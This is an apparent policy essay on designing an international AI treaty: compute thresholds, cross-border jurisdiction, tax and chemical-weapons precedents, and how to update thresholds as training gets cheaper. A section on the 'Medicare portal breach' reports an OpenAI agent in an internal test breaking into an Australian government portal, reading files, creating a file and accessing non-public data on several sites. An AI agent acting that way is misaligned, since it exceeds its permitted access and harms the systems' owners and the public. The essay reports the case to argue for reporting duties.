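A gradual scale works for duties that can vary in amount, such as fees or hours of outside testing. Suppose a developer must pay for tests worth 1 percent of its compute cost above 10^25 FLOP, with compute priced at a standard $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would owe $7,000 and one of 10^26 FLOP would owe $630,000, so a developer would save little by stopping just short of the threshold. But a duty to report an incident or secure the weights can't sensibly be imposed in part, so those duties still need a definite starting point.

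Multi-year averages prevent one unusual year from changing a company's status, but they react slowly to growth. A developer with revenue of $100 million, $400 million and $900 million in successive years passes a $500 million threshold in the third year, yet its three-year average is only $467 million. France went further in 2019 by counting a company as above a threshold only after five consecutive years above it, with a single year below restarting the count.

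Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the reform had not changed the pattern of company sizes by 2022, though the first five-year period was not yet over. In *Amendement no 520*, the members of parliament El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher had warned that companies would plan around the restart, and proposed three years instead. Either delay would be far too long for AI, because a developer could release several generations of models in that time. Size-based duties should therefore start as soon as a developer reaches the size threshold, and any waiting period should apply only to ending them.

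Counting affiliates together stops a company from dividing itself into exempt parts. French courts can treat linked companies as one unit and add up their employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no jump in companies joining groups as they neared 50 employees, and suggest such rules as one explanation. An AI treaty should combine affiliates' compute as well as their revenue when they work on the same model. If one owner's four laboratories each contributed 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the full duties would apply. If the laboratories' projects are unrelated, the treaty should combine only their revenue, since they can still draw on the same money.

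## Applying the duties to companies that work across borders

Adding up the compute of one company's laboratories is harder when they are in different countries, because no single government can inspect them all. A treaty has to specify which state party must make the company comply, and who steps in if that state does nothing.

### One model in four countries

Suppose a company in state A designs a model and rents chips in state B, where the first large training run takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A subsidiary in state C adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and the company then sells the model to users in state D. All four states belong to a treaty that requires notice, testing and security for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The two runs total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold, but any of the four states might have to enforce the duties.

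Which state applies the duties to a company depends on jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make and enforce rules. International law clearly allows a state to make rules for its own territory and for its nationals abroad. Its power to regulate foreign companies through their owners or customers is more disputed. Its power to enforce rules is narrower still. One state's law may cover what a company does in another, but its inspectors cannot enter a data centre there without the other state's consent.

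| Basis of jurisdiction | State that must act | Compute it would count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | B for the first run, C for post-training | 8 × 10^24 in B, 3 × 10^24 in C | Each part is below the threshold |
| Nationality | A for the parent, C for the subsidiary | 8 × 10^24 for the parent, 3 × 10^24 for the subsidiary | Each company is below the threshold |
| Control of the group | A | 1.1 × 10^25 | A cannot inspect the machines |
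| Access to the market | D | 1.1 × 10^25 | D has no hold on a model that nobody sells there |

Under a purely territorial rule, neither state B nor state C would have to act, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold. Drafters can fix this by requiring every host state to count the model's total compute, wherever the developer used it. B would still need the company or C to tell it about the post-training, which happens later in C.

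Rules based on nationality leave the same gap, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered. A's rule for its own nationals therefore covers the parent but not a subsidiary registered in C. The parent could also move its registration to a lenient country without moving its researchers.

A rule based on control makes state A responsible for the parent and every company the parent controls, so one state is responsible for the whole project from the start. But if companies from two countries each own half of a joint venture, both home states could disclaim responsibility for it, so the treaty should hold both responsible until they agree on one.

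A treaty that used every basis at once would close most of these gaps, but the company could face four sets of tests and conflicting orders. For example, C's testers might demand a copy of the weights that A's export controls forbid the parent to send.

Naming a lead state would be simpler. As the lead, State A would receive the notice, organise the tests and send the results to the other states. State B would confirm the chip-hours and stop the run if necessary. State C would protect any weights held there, and State D would keep the model off sale until it had the results. If State A had done nothing after 30 days, State B would take over as lead because it hosted the largest share of the compute.

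### When the home state stays outside the treaty

If A never joins, it owes the other three nothing, and B has to lead from the start. B can still make the company disclose its plans as a condition of using the chips. C can give orders to the subsidiary, and D can refuse to let the model be sold. B should also count any training done in A, because otherwise the company could do most of the training at home and only the last part in a member state.

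The company might respond by building its own data centre in A and moving the post-training there. B and C would then have nothing to regulate, and D could act only if the company wanted to sell in D. If the company used the model only for its own research, no state party would have jurisdiction over the project on any of the four bases. The other governments would have to pressure A or make it harder for A to get chips.

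### Foreign sellers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's position resembles D's. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers established elsewhere (Article 2). The compute presumption is based on cumulative training compute, so splitting the work between B and C would not bring the model below 10^25 FLOP.

Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. South Korea's local representative is a similar point of contact.

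The developer's representative gives the EU a point of contact and some early warning, but it may have little money and no model weights for regulators to inspect. The developer is liable for any fines. If it ignores them and has no property in the EU, the Commission can only keep the model off the market.

### Nationals abroad and trade with non-parties

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do. Each state must also extend its criminal law to forbidden acts by its nationals anywhere in the world, but this duty covers only "natural persons", not companies.

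Under an AI treaty with the same wording, state A would need the power to prosecute an engineer who flew to a non-party state to carry out a banned training run. It could choose to prosecute the company that sent her, but would not have to. Since companies carry out nearly all large training runs, an AI treaty should extend the duty to companies registered in A and to foreign subsidiaries they control.

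States have been slow to write even the narrower duty into national law. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) found that, by July 2024, 131 of the 193 states parties had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad and another seven had done so in part. The other 55, more than a quarter, had not done so 27 years after the Convention entered into force. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counted 27 states that had not reported any implementing law, and only nine of them had answered that year's request for information. These figures rely on states' own reports, so the true position may be worse.

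The Convention also limits trade with countries outside it. Parties may not send them Schedule 1 chemicals or, with some exceptions, Schedule 2 chemicals. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only with assurances of permitted use. Countries that stay outside therefore lose some trade. American chemical companies pressed the US Senate to ratify in 1997 partly because they expected to lose foreign sales otherwise.

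Two AI proposals would apply the same pressure through chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website goes further. It would allow only parties to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and would require parties to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop such development in non-party states.

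Either rule could work well against a country that has to import its chips, but would work badly against the United States. US companies design most of the advanced chips that other countries want, so the United States could respond to an embargo with its own.

### What the minimum tax does when a home state refuses

Tax authorities face the same difficulty with multinational companies that book their profits in low-tax countries. Governments negotiated a global minimum tax through the OECD to make large groups pay at least 15 percent in each country where they earn profits. It applies to groups whose consolidated revenue (parent and subsidiaries combined) reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years. Each participating country puts the common rules into its own law.

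If a group pays too little tax in one country, the rules set the order in which governments may collect the difference. According to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*, the country where the profit arises comes first, then the parent's home country, then other countries where the group operates. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) describes the last rule as a backstop for cases where the others have not fully applied.

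Suppose the subsidiary in C earns €100 million and pays €9 million in tax. Leaving aside the deductions for payroll and equipment, the group is €6 million short of the minimum. C can collect the €6 million with a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, A can collect it from the parent.

If A has no such rule either, B and D can use the backstop, provided the group has staff or property there. The backstop divides the money half by number of employees and half by the value of buildings and equipment. If the group has 300 employees and €40 million of equipment in B, and 100 employees and €10 million of equipment in D, B's share is the average of 75 and 80 percent, or 77.5 percent. B would receive €4.65 million and D €1.35 million.

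C therefore gains little by not collecting the tax, because another government can collect it instead. The backstop also applies to low-taxed profits in the parent's own country. If the group earned €200 million in A and paid 12 percent tax on it, B and D could claim the missing €6 million even if A never agreed to the minimum.

The United States objected to this. According to the Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), President Trump declared on his first day back in office in January 2025 that the tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026) reports that Washington regarded the backstop as an extraterritorial tax, and that in May Congress considered extra taxes on payments to people and companies from countries that used it. In June the other members of the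 G7 agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes.

The wider negotiations ended on 5 January 2026 with a package that 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted. Groups with an American parent can choose exemption from both the parent-country rule and the backstop once other countries have written the exemption into their laws. They still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits. If the parent in the example is American, C can still collect its €6 million, but no other country can collect that money if C chooses not to.

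The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) says that the deal preserves the gains made so far. This claim has some support, since the exemption requires the home country to have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and its own minimum tax, and American groups remain under the original rules for 2024 and 2025 (EY, 2026). However, the United States was the only country listed as qualifying in January, and A&O Shearman suspects that the criteria may have been written with that result in mind.

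The episode suggests that a powerful home state can negotiate an exemption for its companies from an AI treaty fallback that covers their work at home. The rule that survived taxes profits where they arise, which corresponds to B's duty to control training on its own territory. An exemption for American developers would do more damage than the tax exemption, because they train many of the models that the treaty would be meant to cover. It might also attract developers from other countries. The OECD will review the tax deal by 2029, including whether companies have moved their headquarters to benefit from it.

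Another limit of the tax backstop is that it depends on staff and property. The company in the four-state case has neither in B or D if it only rents chips in one and sells online in the other. A fallback for AI should depend on the cloud contract and the sale instead.

### Cloud companies and divided training runs

The cloud company in B already has billing records for the run, and it can switch the chips off. A treaty could require it to report any customer that uses more than 10^24 FLOP and to stop work when B's authority orders it to. The company may itself belong to a group based in another country. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, which would have given the US government information about activity outside the United States. Under a treaty, B should receive the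 report first, since only B can send inspectors to the building.

The report has to name the final customer. If a broker rents the chips and resells the time, the cloud company's records may show only the broker.

A developer might also divide a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among data centres in three countries. Each country would host 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for full duties but above the one for cloud reports. If each report also names the customer's ultimate parent, the treaty's secretariat can add up the three amounts and ask the developer whether it used them to train one model. When the developer used them for three unrelated models, it could show its training records to the lead state rather than to the secretariat.

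### The Medicare portal breach

An incident abroad can affect a country that had no part in training or selling the model. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

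The news took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
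| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the method. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

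Early information turned out to be incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five sites, some of it non-public. A treaty should therefore require a short first notice and later corrections, instead of one complete report.

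A 15-day limit like California's, counted from OpenAI's internal record, would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before the email. It would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because OpenAI found the breach by searching old records. A duty to monitor agents while they work is needed to address that part. A duty to report only to the developer's home state would not have guaranteed that Australia was told.

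The developer should notify the affected organisation, the affected state and its own government at the same time. Each state would need one contact point, staffed day and night, to pass the notice to the right ministers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. It requires each party to name a national authority, and 192 of its 193 parties have done so. A common form would also help because a developer may have many organisations to notify. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

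If the United States stays outside such a treaty, Australia can still impose the duty on OpenAI through its own law. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Britain is considering a similar law for serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

### Making market access conditional

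Australia alone is a small part of a large developer's market. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers, influential countries that are not superpowers, to act together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined market only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. They could also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents.

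In the four-state case, dozens of governments of the company's other customers would join D, so the company could no longer give up D's market at little cost. It would also face one set of tests instead of many. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement of this kind with a more ambitious aim, and it also does not assume that the superpowers will cooperate at first.

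The objection to such conditions is that they impose rules on states that never agreed to them. A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, but if a company has to change how it trains a model in A to sell it in D, then D is in practice regulating work in A. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes this point and criticises the broader strategy of using middle powers to influence American developers. Voters in A also cannot vote out D's government if its rules are foolish.

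Supporters can reply that A itself has no obligations under the treaty. The company may still train models however it likes and sell them elsewhere. Governments also routinely refuse foreign products that fail their safety tests. Supporters can add that the risks cross borders without anyone's consent, as the breach in Australia did.

The EU has already applied this reasoning to airlines. From 2012 it required them to hold emission permits for whole flights to and from its airports, including the part outside European airspace. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the rule because it applied only to aircraft that used an EU airport. But China, India and the United States objected strongly, and in November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe. The same month, the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American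 airlines to comply.

The reply is enough to justify the condition in law, but it doesn't protect the middle powers from retaliation. They could reduce friction by holding their own developers to the same tests and accepting A's results where A's tests are as strict. They would also have to be willing to go without a leading model if its developer refused the condition.

The Medicare case shows another weakness of relying on market access. The agent that entered the portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so testing each product before sale would have missed it. To cover such agents, the middle powers would have to make access depend on how the company tests and uses its models internally, including work it does entirely in A. That condition would address more of the danger, but A's government would have more reason to oppose it.

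## Keeping a threshold meaningful as training gets cheaper

A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years, even if governments agree on who enforces it. As training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, and a rule written for a handful of leading developers starts to cover ordinary ones. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

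### More models above the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 published models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch inferred many of the totals from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It estimates the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they have been since 2010. If investment booms, the projection rises to 80 models in 2027 and 528 in 2030. If investment stalls, it falls to about 10 and 61, which is still a sixfold increase between those years.

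These projections cover only notable models, such as widely cited or record-setting ones, and count all versions built on one large run as a single model. The real totals will be higher, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI considered only 156 notable.

Another forecast from 2025, which draws on the same database, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The European Commission had 36 people evaluating models in July 2026. If that number stayed the same, each person would have about three to nine models above 10^25 FLOP to examine.

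The counts rise because the largest runs keep growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when it was written. A shortage of power or chips, nervous investors or tight regulation could slow this growth.

### Equal ability below the threshold

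Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. An ability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after t years. It becomes ten times cheaper when g^t = 10, which gives:

t = ln 10 / ln g

The difficulty is finding g. The usual figure, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

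error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Better methods let a developer do more with the same N and D, so the paper replaces them with "effective" values that grow exponentially. The growth rate that best fits past models gives the yearly gain. This method measures prediction error rather than useful ability, and it focuses on the first large training run.

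Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more directly. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale and related each model's position on it to its training compute:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

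That result is based on only 12 Llama models. Using one model family at a time gives a central estimate of fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on the family, and the full range is from onefold (no gain) to fiftyfold.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach that score and measures how fast that minimum falls. The median across scores is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

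| Yearly gain (g) | Time until an ability is ten times cheaper | FLOP needed in two years to match a 10^26 model today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Five years is too far to extrapolate the 60-fold rate. If it lasted that long, a single H100 could match today's 10^26 model after about two minutes of training at full speed. The estimate is also sensitive to unusual models. At one score, the method gives a gain of 30,000-fold a year, partly because it starts from Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less.

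Still, the evidence since 2023 suggests a rate of more than threefold a year. In the discussion published with *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the paper's method unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of tenfold, with a likely range of 2- to 50-fold.

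Estimates of the catch-up rate differ partly because MIRI's method includes models distilled from stronger ones, while Ho and colleagues exclude those they know to be distilled. Where developers are allowed to train frontier models and sell access to them, the faster rate is the relevant one, because others can learn from those models. If a treaty stopped anyone from building the first dangerous model, there would be no such model to distill, and the slower rate would be a better guide.

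The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested older and newer training methods on small models. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at that scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. If so, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP goes out of date more slowly than one of 10^26 FLOP. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to frontier runs means extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

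### Ability that the training total leaves out

Better data probably explains more of the gain than better design. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add synthetic data, much of it written by stronger models, for the tasks they care about. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made GPT-5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is about a year of normal frontier progress ahead of GPT-4.5. A threshold set between their training compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. OpenAI has not published either total, and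 Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not follow the same pattern.

A finished model can also do better by using more compute to answer. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 when it reasons at length and 41 when it does not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a user can let a model make many attempts and keep the best, or give it documents to search. These methods add a cost to each task, which limits large-scale use but may not deter an attacker. MIRI cites an experiment in which models wrote working computer exploits for about $24 each.

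Other developers then copy the ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that open models small enough to run on a personal computer are less than a year behind the frontier. A government that relies on a compute threshold to contain an ability may therefore have only months to prepare for its spread.

### Raising a filter and lowering a limit

A compute threshold can be a filter that selects leading models for examination, or a limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach. As training gets cheaper, the threshold has to rise to serve the first purpose and fall to serve the second.

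Suppose a filter meant to select the largest training runs and a limit meant to block a fixed level of capability both start at 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the filter has to rise to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years to keep pace with them. If training also becomes six times more efficient each year, the limit has to fall to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP over the same period to block the same capability. The two thresholds are then 27,000 times apart, and any single number between them would select too many models for the filter's purpose and too few for the limit's.

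Raising a compute threshold makes sense when its aim is to study what is new. The EU's presumption has this aim, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because better models exist. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP exempts the models in between from examination, and models trained with that much compute become more capable each year. Drafters should raise it only if tests show that the exempted models are harmless.

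### Remedies and their weaknesses

Scheduled review is the simplest remedy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that reviewers be able to replace the measure as well as change the number, which would help if training compute stopped predicting ability. But the limit becomes outdated between reviews. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, a limit reviewed every three years would be 216 times too high just before each review. Review also has no effect if the states that benefit from the old figure refuse to act.

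Drafters could instead define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Under the second forecast above, a threshold of one-tenth of that run would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small agency could handle. But the threshold would rise whether or not the models below it were safe. One developer could also raise it for everyone with a single wasteful run, and nobody else could calculate it if that developer kept the run's compute secret.

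Effective compute adjusts each run for progress in methods:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain since a base year

A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year would count as 1.8 × 10^25 at a threefold yearly gain, a little above the European figure, but as 5.1 × 10^26 at a 16-fold gain, far above the American one. A developer could reasonably contest any factor the regulator chose. Using a single factor for every company also ignores differences in skill and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, overstates the progress of small runs. Effective compute is useful for research and for reviewing a threshold, but too uncertain to determine who has broken the law.

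A limit that falls automatically can directly offset gains in training efficiency until it reaches the level of ordinary computing. If MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP were divided by six each year, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which one H100 could perform in about four and a half months at 40 percent of full speed. The permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. *The Closing Window* accepts that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A falling limit would therefore keep compute controls workable for longer, and how much longer depends on g.

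Capability tests can catch models that a compute threshold misses, and they can also help set the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests comparing the threshold with known capability benchmarks and adjusting it accordingly. If testers found a dangerous ability in a model trained with half the threshold amount of compute, the parties would have a specific reason to lower the threshold. This requires testers to examine models below the threshold, and they can detect a dangerous ability only after a model has been trained.

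The remaining option is to slow the gains themselves by restricting research. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need such restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, because nobody can take back a published method. Inspectors might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to a country outside the treaty, and a state that bars inspectors from its military data centres would probably bar them from its classified research as well. Tracking people will also achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research.

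Restricting compute might also slow research, since, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, researchers need compute for experiments to develop and check new methods. It is doubtful how much this would help, because Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's growing advantage in experiments 10,000 times smaller than the runs MIRI would monitor. Limits on algorithms would also miss much of the progress if most of it comes from better data. Governments would be asking scientists to accept close supervision for an uncertain gain, which is hard to justify unless they already believe the next models could be catastrophic.

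### Who can change the number

Unless a fully automatic formula updates the threshold, someone needs the power to revise it. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission is supposed to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. It does this by delegated act, a form of EU legislation that does not need a full vote of approval. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

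California's procedure is weaker, because the changes its yearly review recommends take effect only if the legislature passes them. A recommendation to lower the 10^26 threshold could therefore meet the same lobbying as the original bill.

A treaty can go further than either if its members agree in advance to accept later changes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers through "adjustments". A party proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus there, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 2007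 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerants by ten years.

Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could likewise treat a change to a FLOP figure as an adjustment and a new limit on the compute used to run models as an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it favours the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days later. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

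The parties first used this procedure to change the schedules after the 2018 Novichok poisonings in England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these nerve agents to Schedule 1. The Council agreed in January 2019, but Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected. The conference adopted versions of both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

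The delay did limited harm because using any nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal. There is no similar general ban for AI training, so a run below the old compute limit stays lawful until the new limit applies. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would improve about 20-fold in 20 months. An AI treaty that copied the chemical procedure should therefore shorten the deadlines and remove any single state's right to hold up a change.

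### An update clause over five years

The following clause uses the two thresholds suggested earlier, 10^24 FLOP for notice and 10^25 FLOP for testing, and adjusts them separately. Its figures are illustrative.

> Each January the technical panel shall identify the five developers with the largest training runs to date, take the largest run from each, and publish the median compute. It shall also publish its best estimate of the year's efficiency gain, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen. The testing threshold shall become one-tenth of the median, but shall not rise if a model trained with less compute than the proposed new threshold has reached the warning level for a dangerous ability. The panel shall divide the notice threshold by the estimated efficiency gain, but by no more than ten in one year, and shall not set it below 10^22 FLOP.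 The national authority may test any model above the notice threshold. The new figures shall bind every state party from 1 May, without ratification, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to postpone them, for no longer than a year. Every third year the parties shall decide whether training compute is still a suitable measure.

Using the median of five developers prevents one huge run from lifting the threshold for everyone. The table assumes that the median starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, close to the pace in *AI in 2030*. One column assumes that in year 2 the authority finds a model that is at the warning level but would have been exempt under the higher testing threshold.

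| Year | Median run | Testing threshold, no warning | Testing threshold, warning in year 2 | Notice threshold, threefold gain | Notice threshold, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
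| 4 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| 5 | 10^29 | 10^28 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^22 | 10^22 |

Without a warning, the testing threshold rises a thousandfold and the number of models to test each year stays fairly steady. After a warning, the threshold would probably never rise again, since each year of progress lets smaller training runs reach the same ability. By year 5 the median run would be about 2,500 times the threshold, and the authority might have hundreds of models to test. The parties would need to plan for the cost of this testing from the start, perhaps by charging the largest developers more.

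If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the notice threshold reaches its minimum of 10^22 FLOP in year 3. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's chip price, so university groups would be filing notices, and each notice should take only minutes to complete. By year 5, at the same rate, a run of 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP could match what had taken 10^24 at the start, but it would fall below the minimum and nobody would have to report it. Governments would then depend on incident reports, controls on publishing dangerous models and better defences against their misuse.

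The panel's estimate should be more accurate than today's estimates. Researchers now have to guess how much compute most models used, which is one reason their results vary so widely. The panel would get those totals from the treaty's notices, and it could repeat a fixed set of secret tests every year to find the least compute a model needs to reach the same score. Developers might still dispute the result, but the maximum factor of ten in paragraph 3 would limit the effect of one bad estimate.

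National statutes should refer to the figure in force under the treaty, so that legislatures need not amend them every spring. Some constitutions let a parliament delegate its power in this way only within limits. In those countries, the minimum of 10^22 FLOP and the yearly maximum would help, because lawmakers could see before ratification how far the notice duty might reach. Paragraph 2 sets no upper bound on the testing threshold, so a cautious legislature might ask for one.
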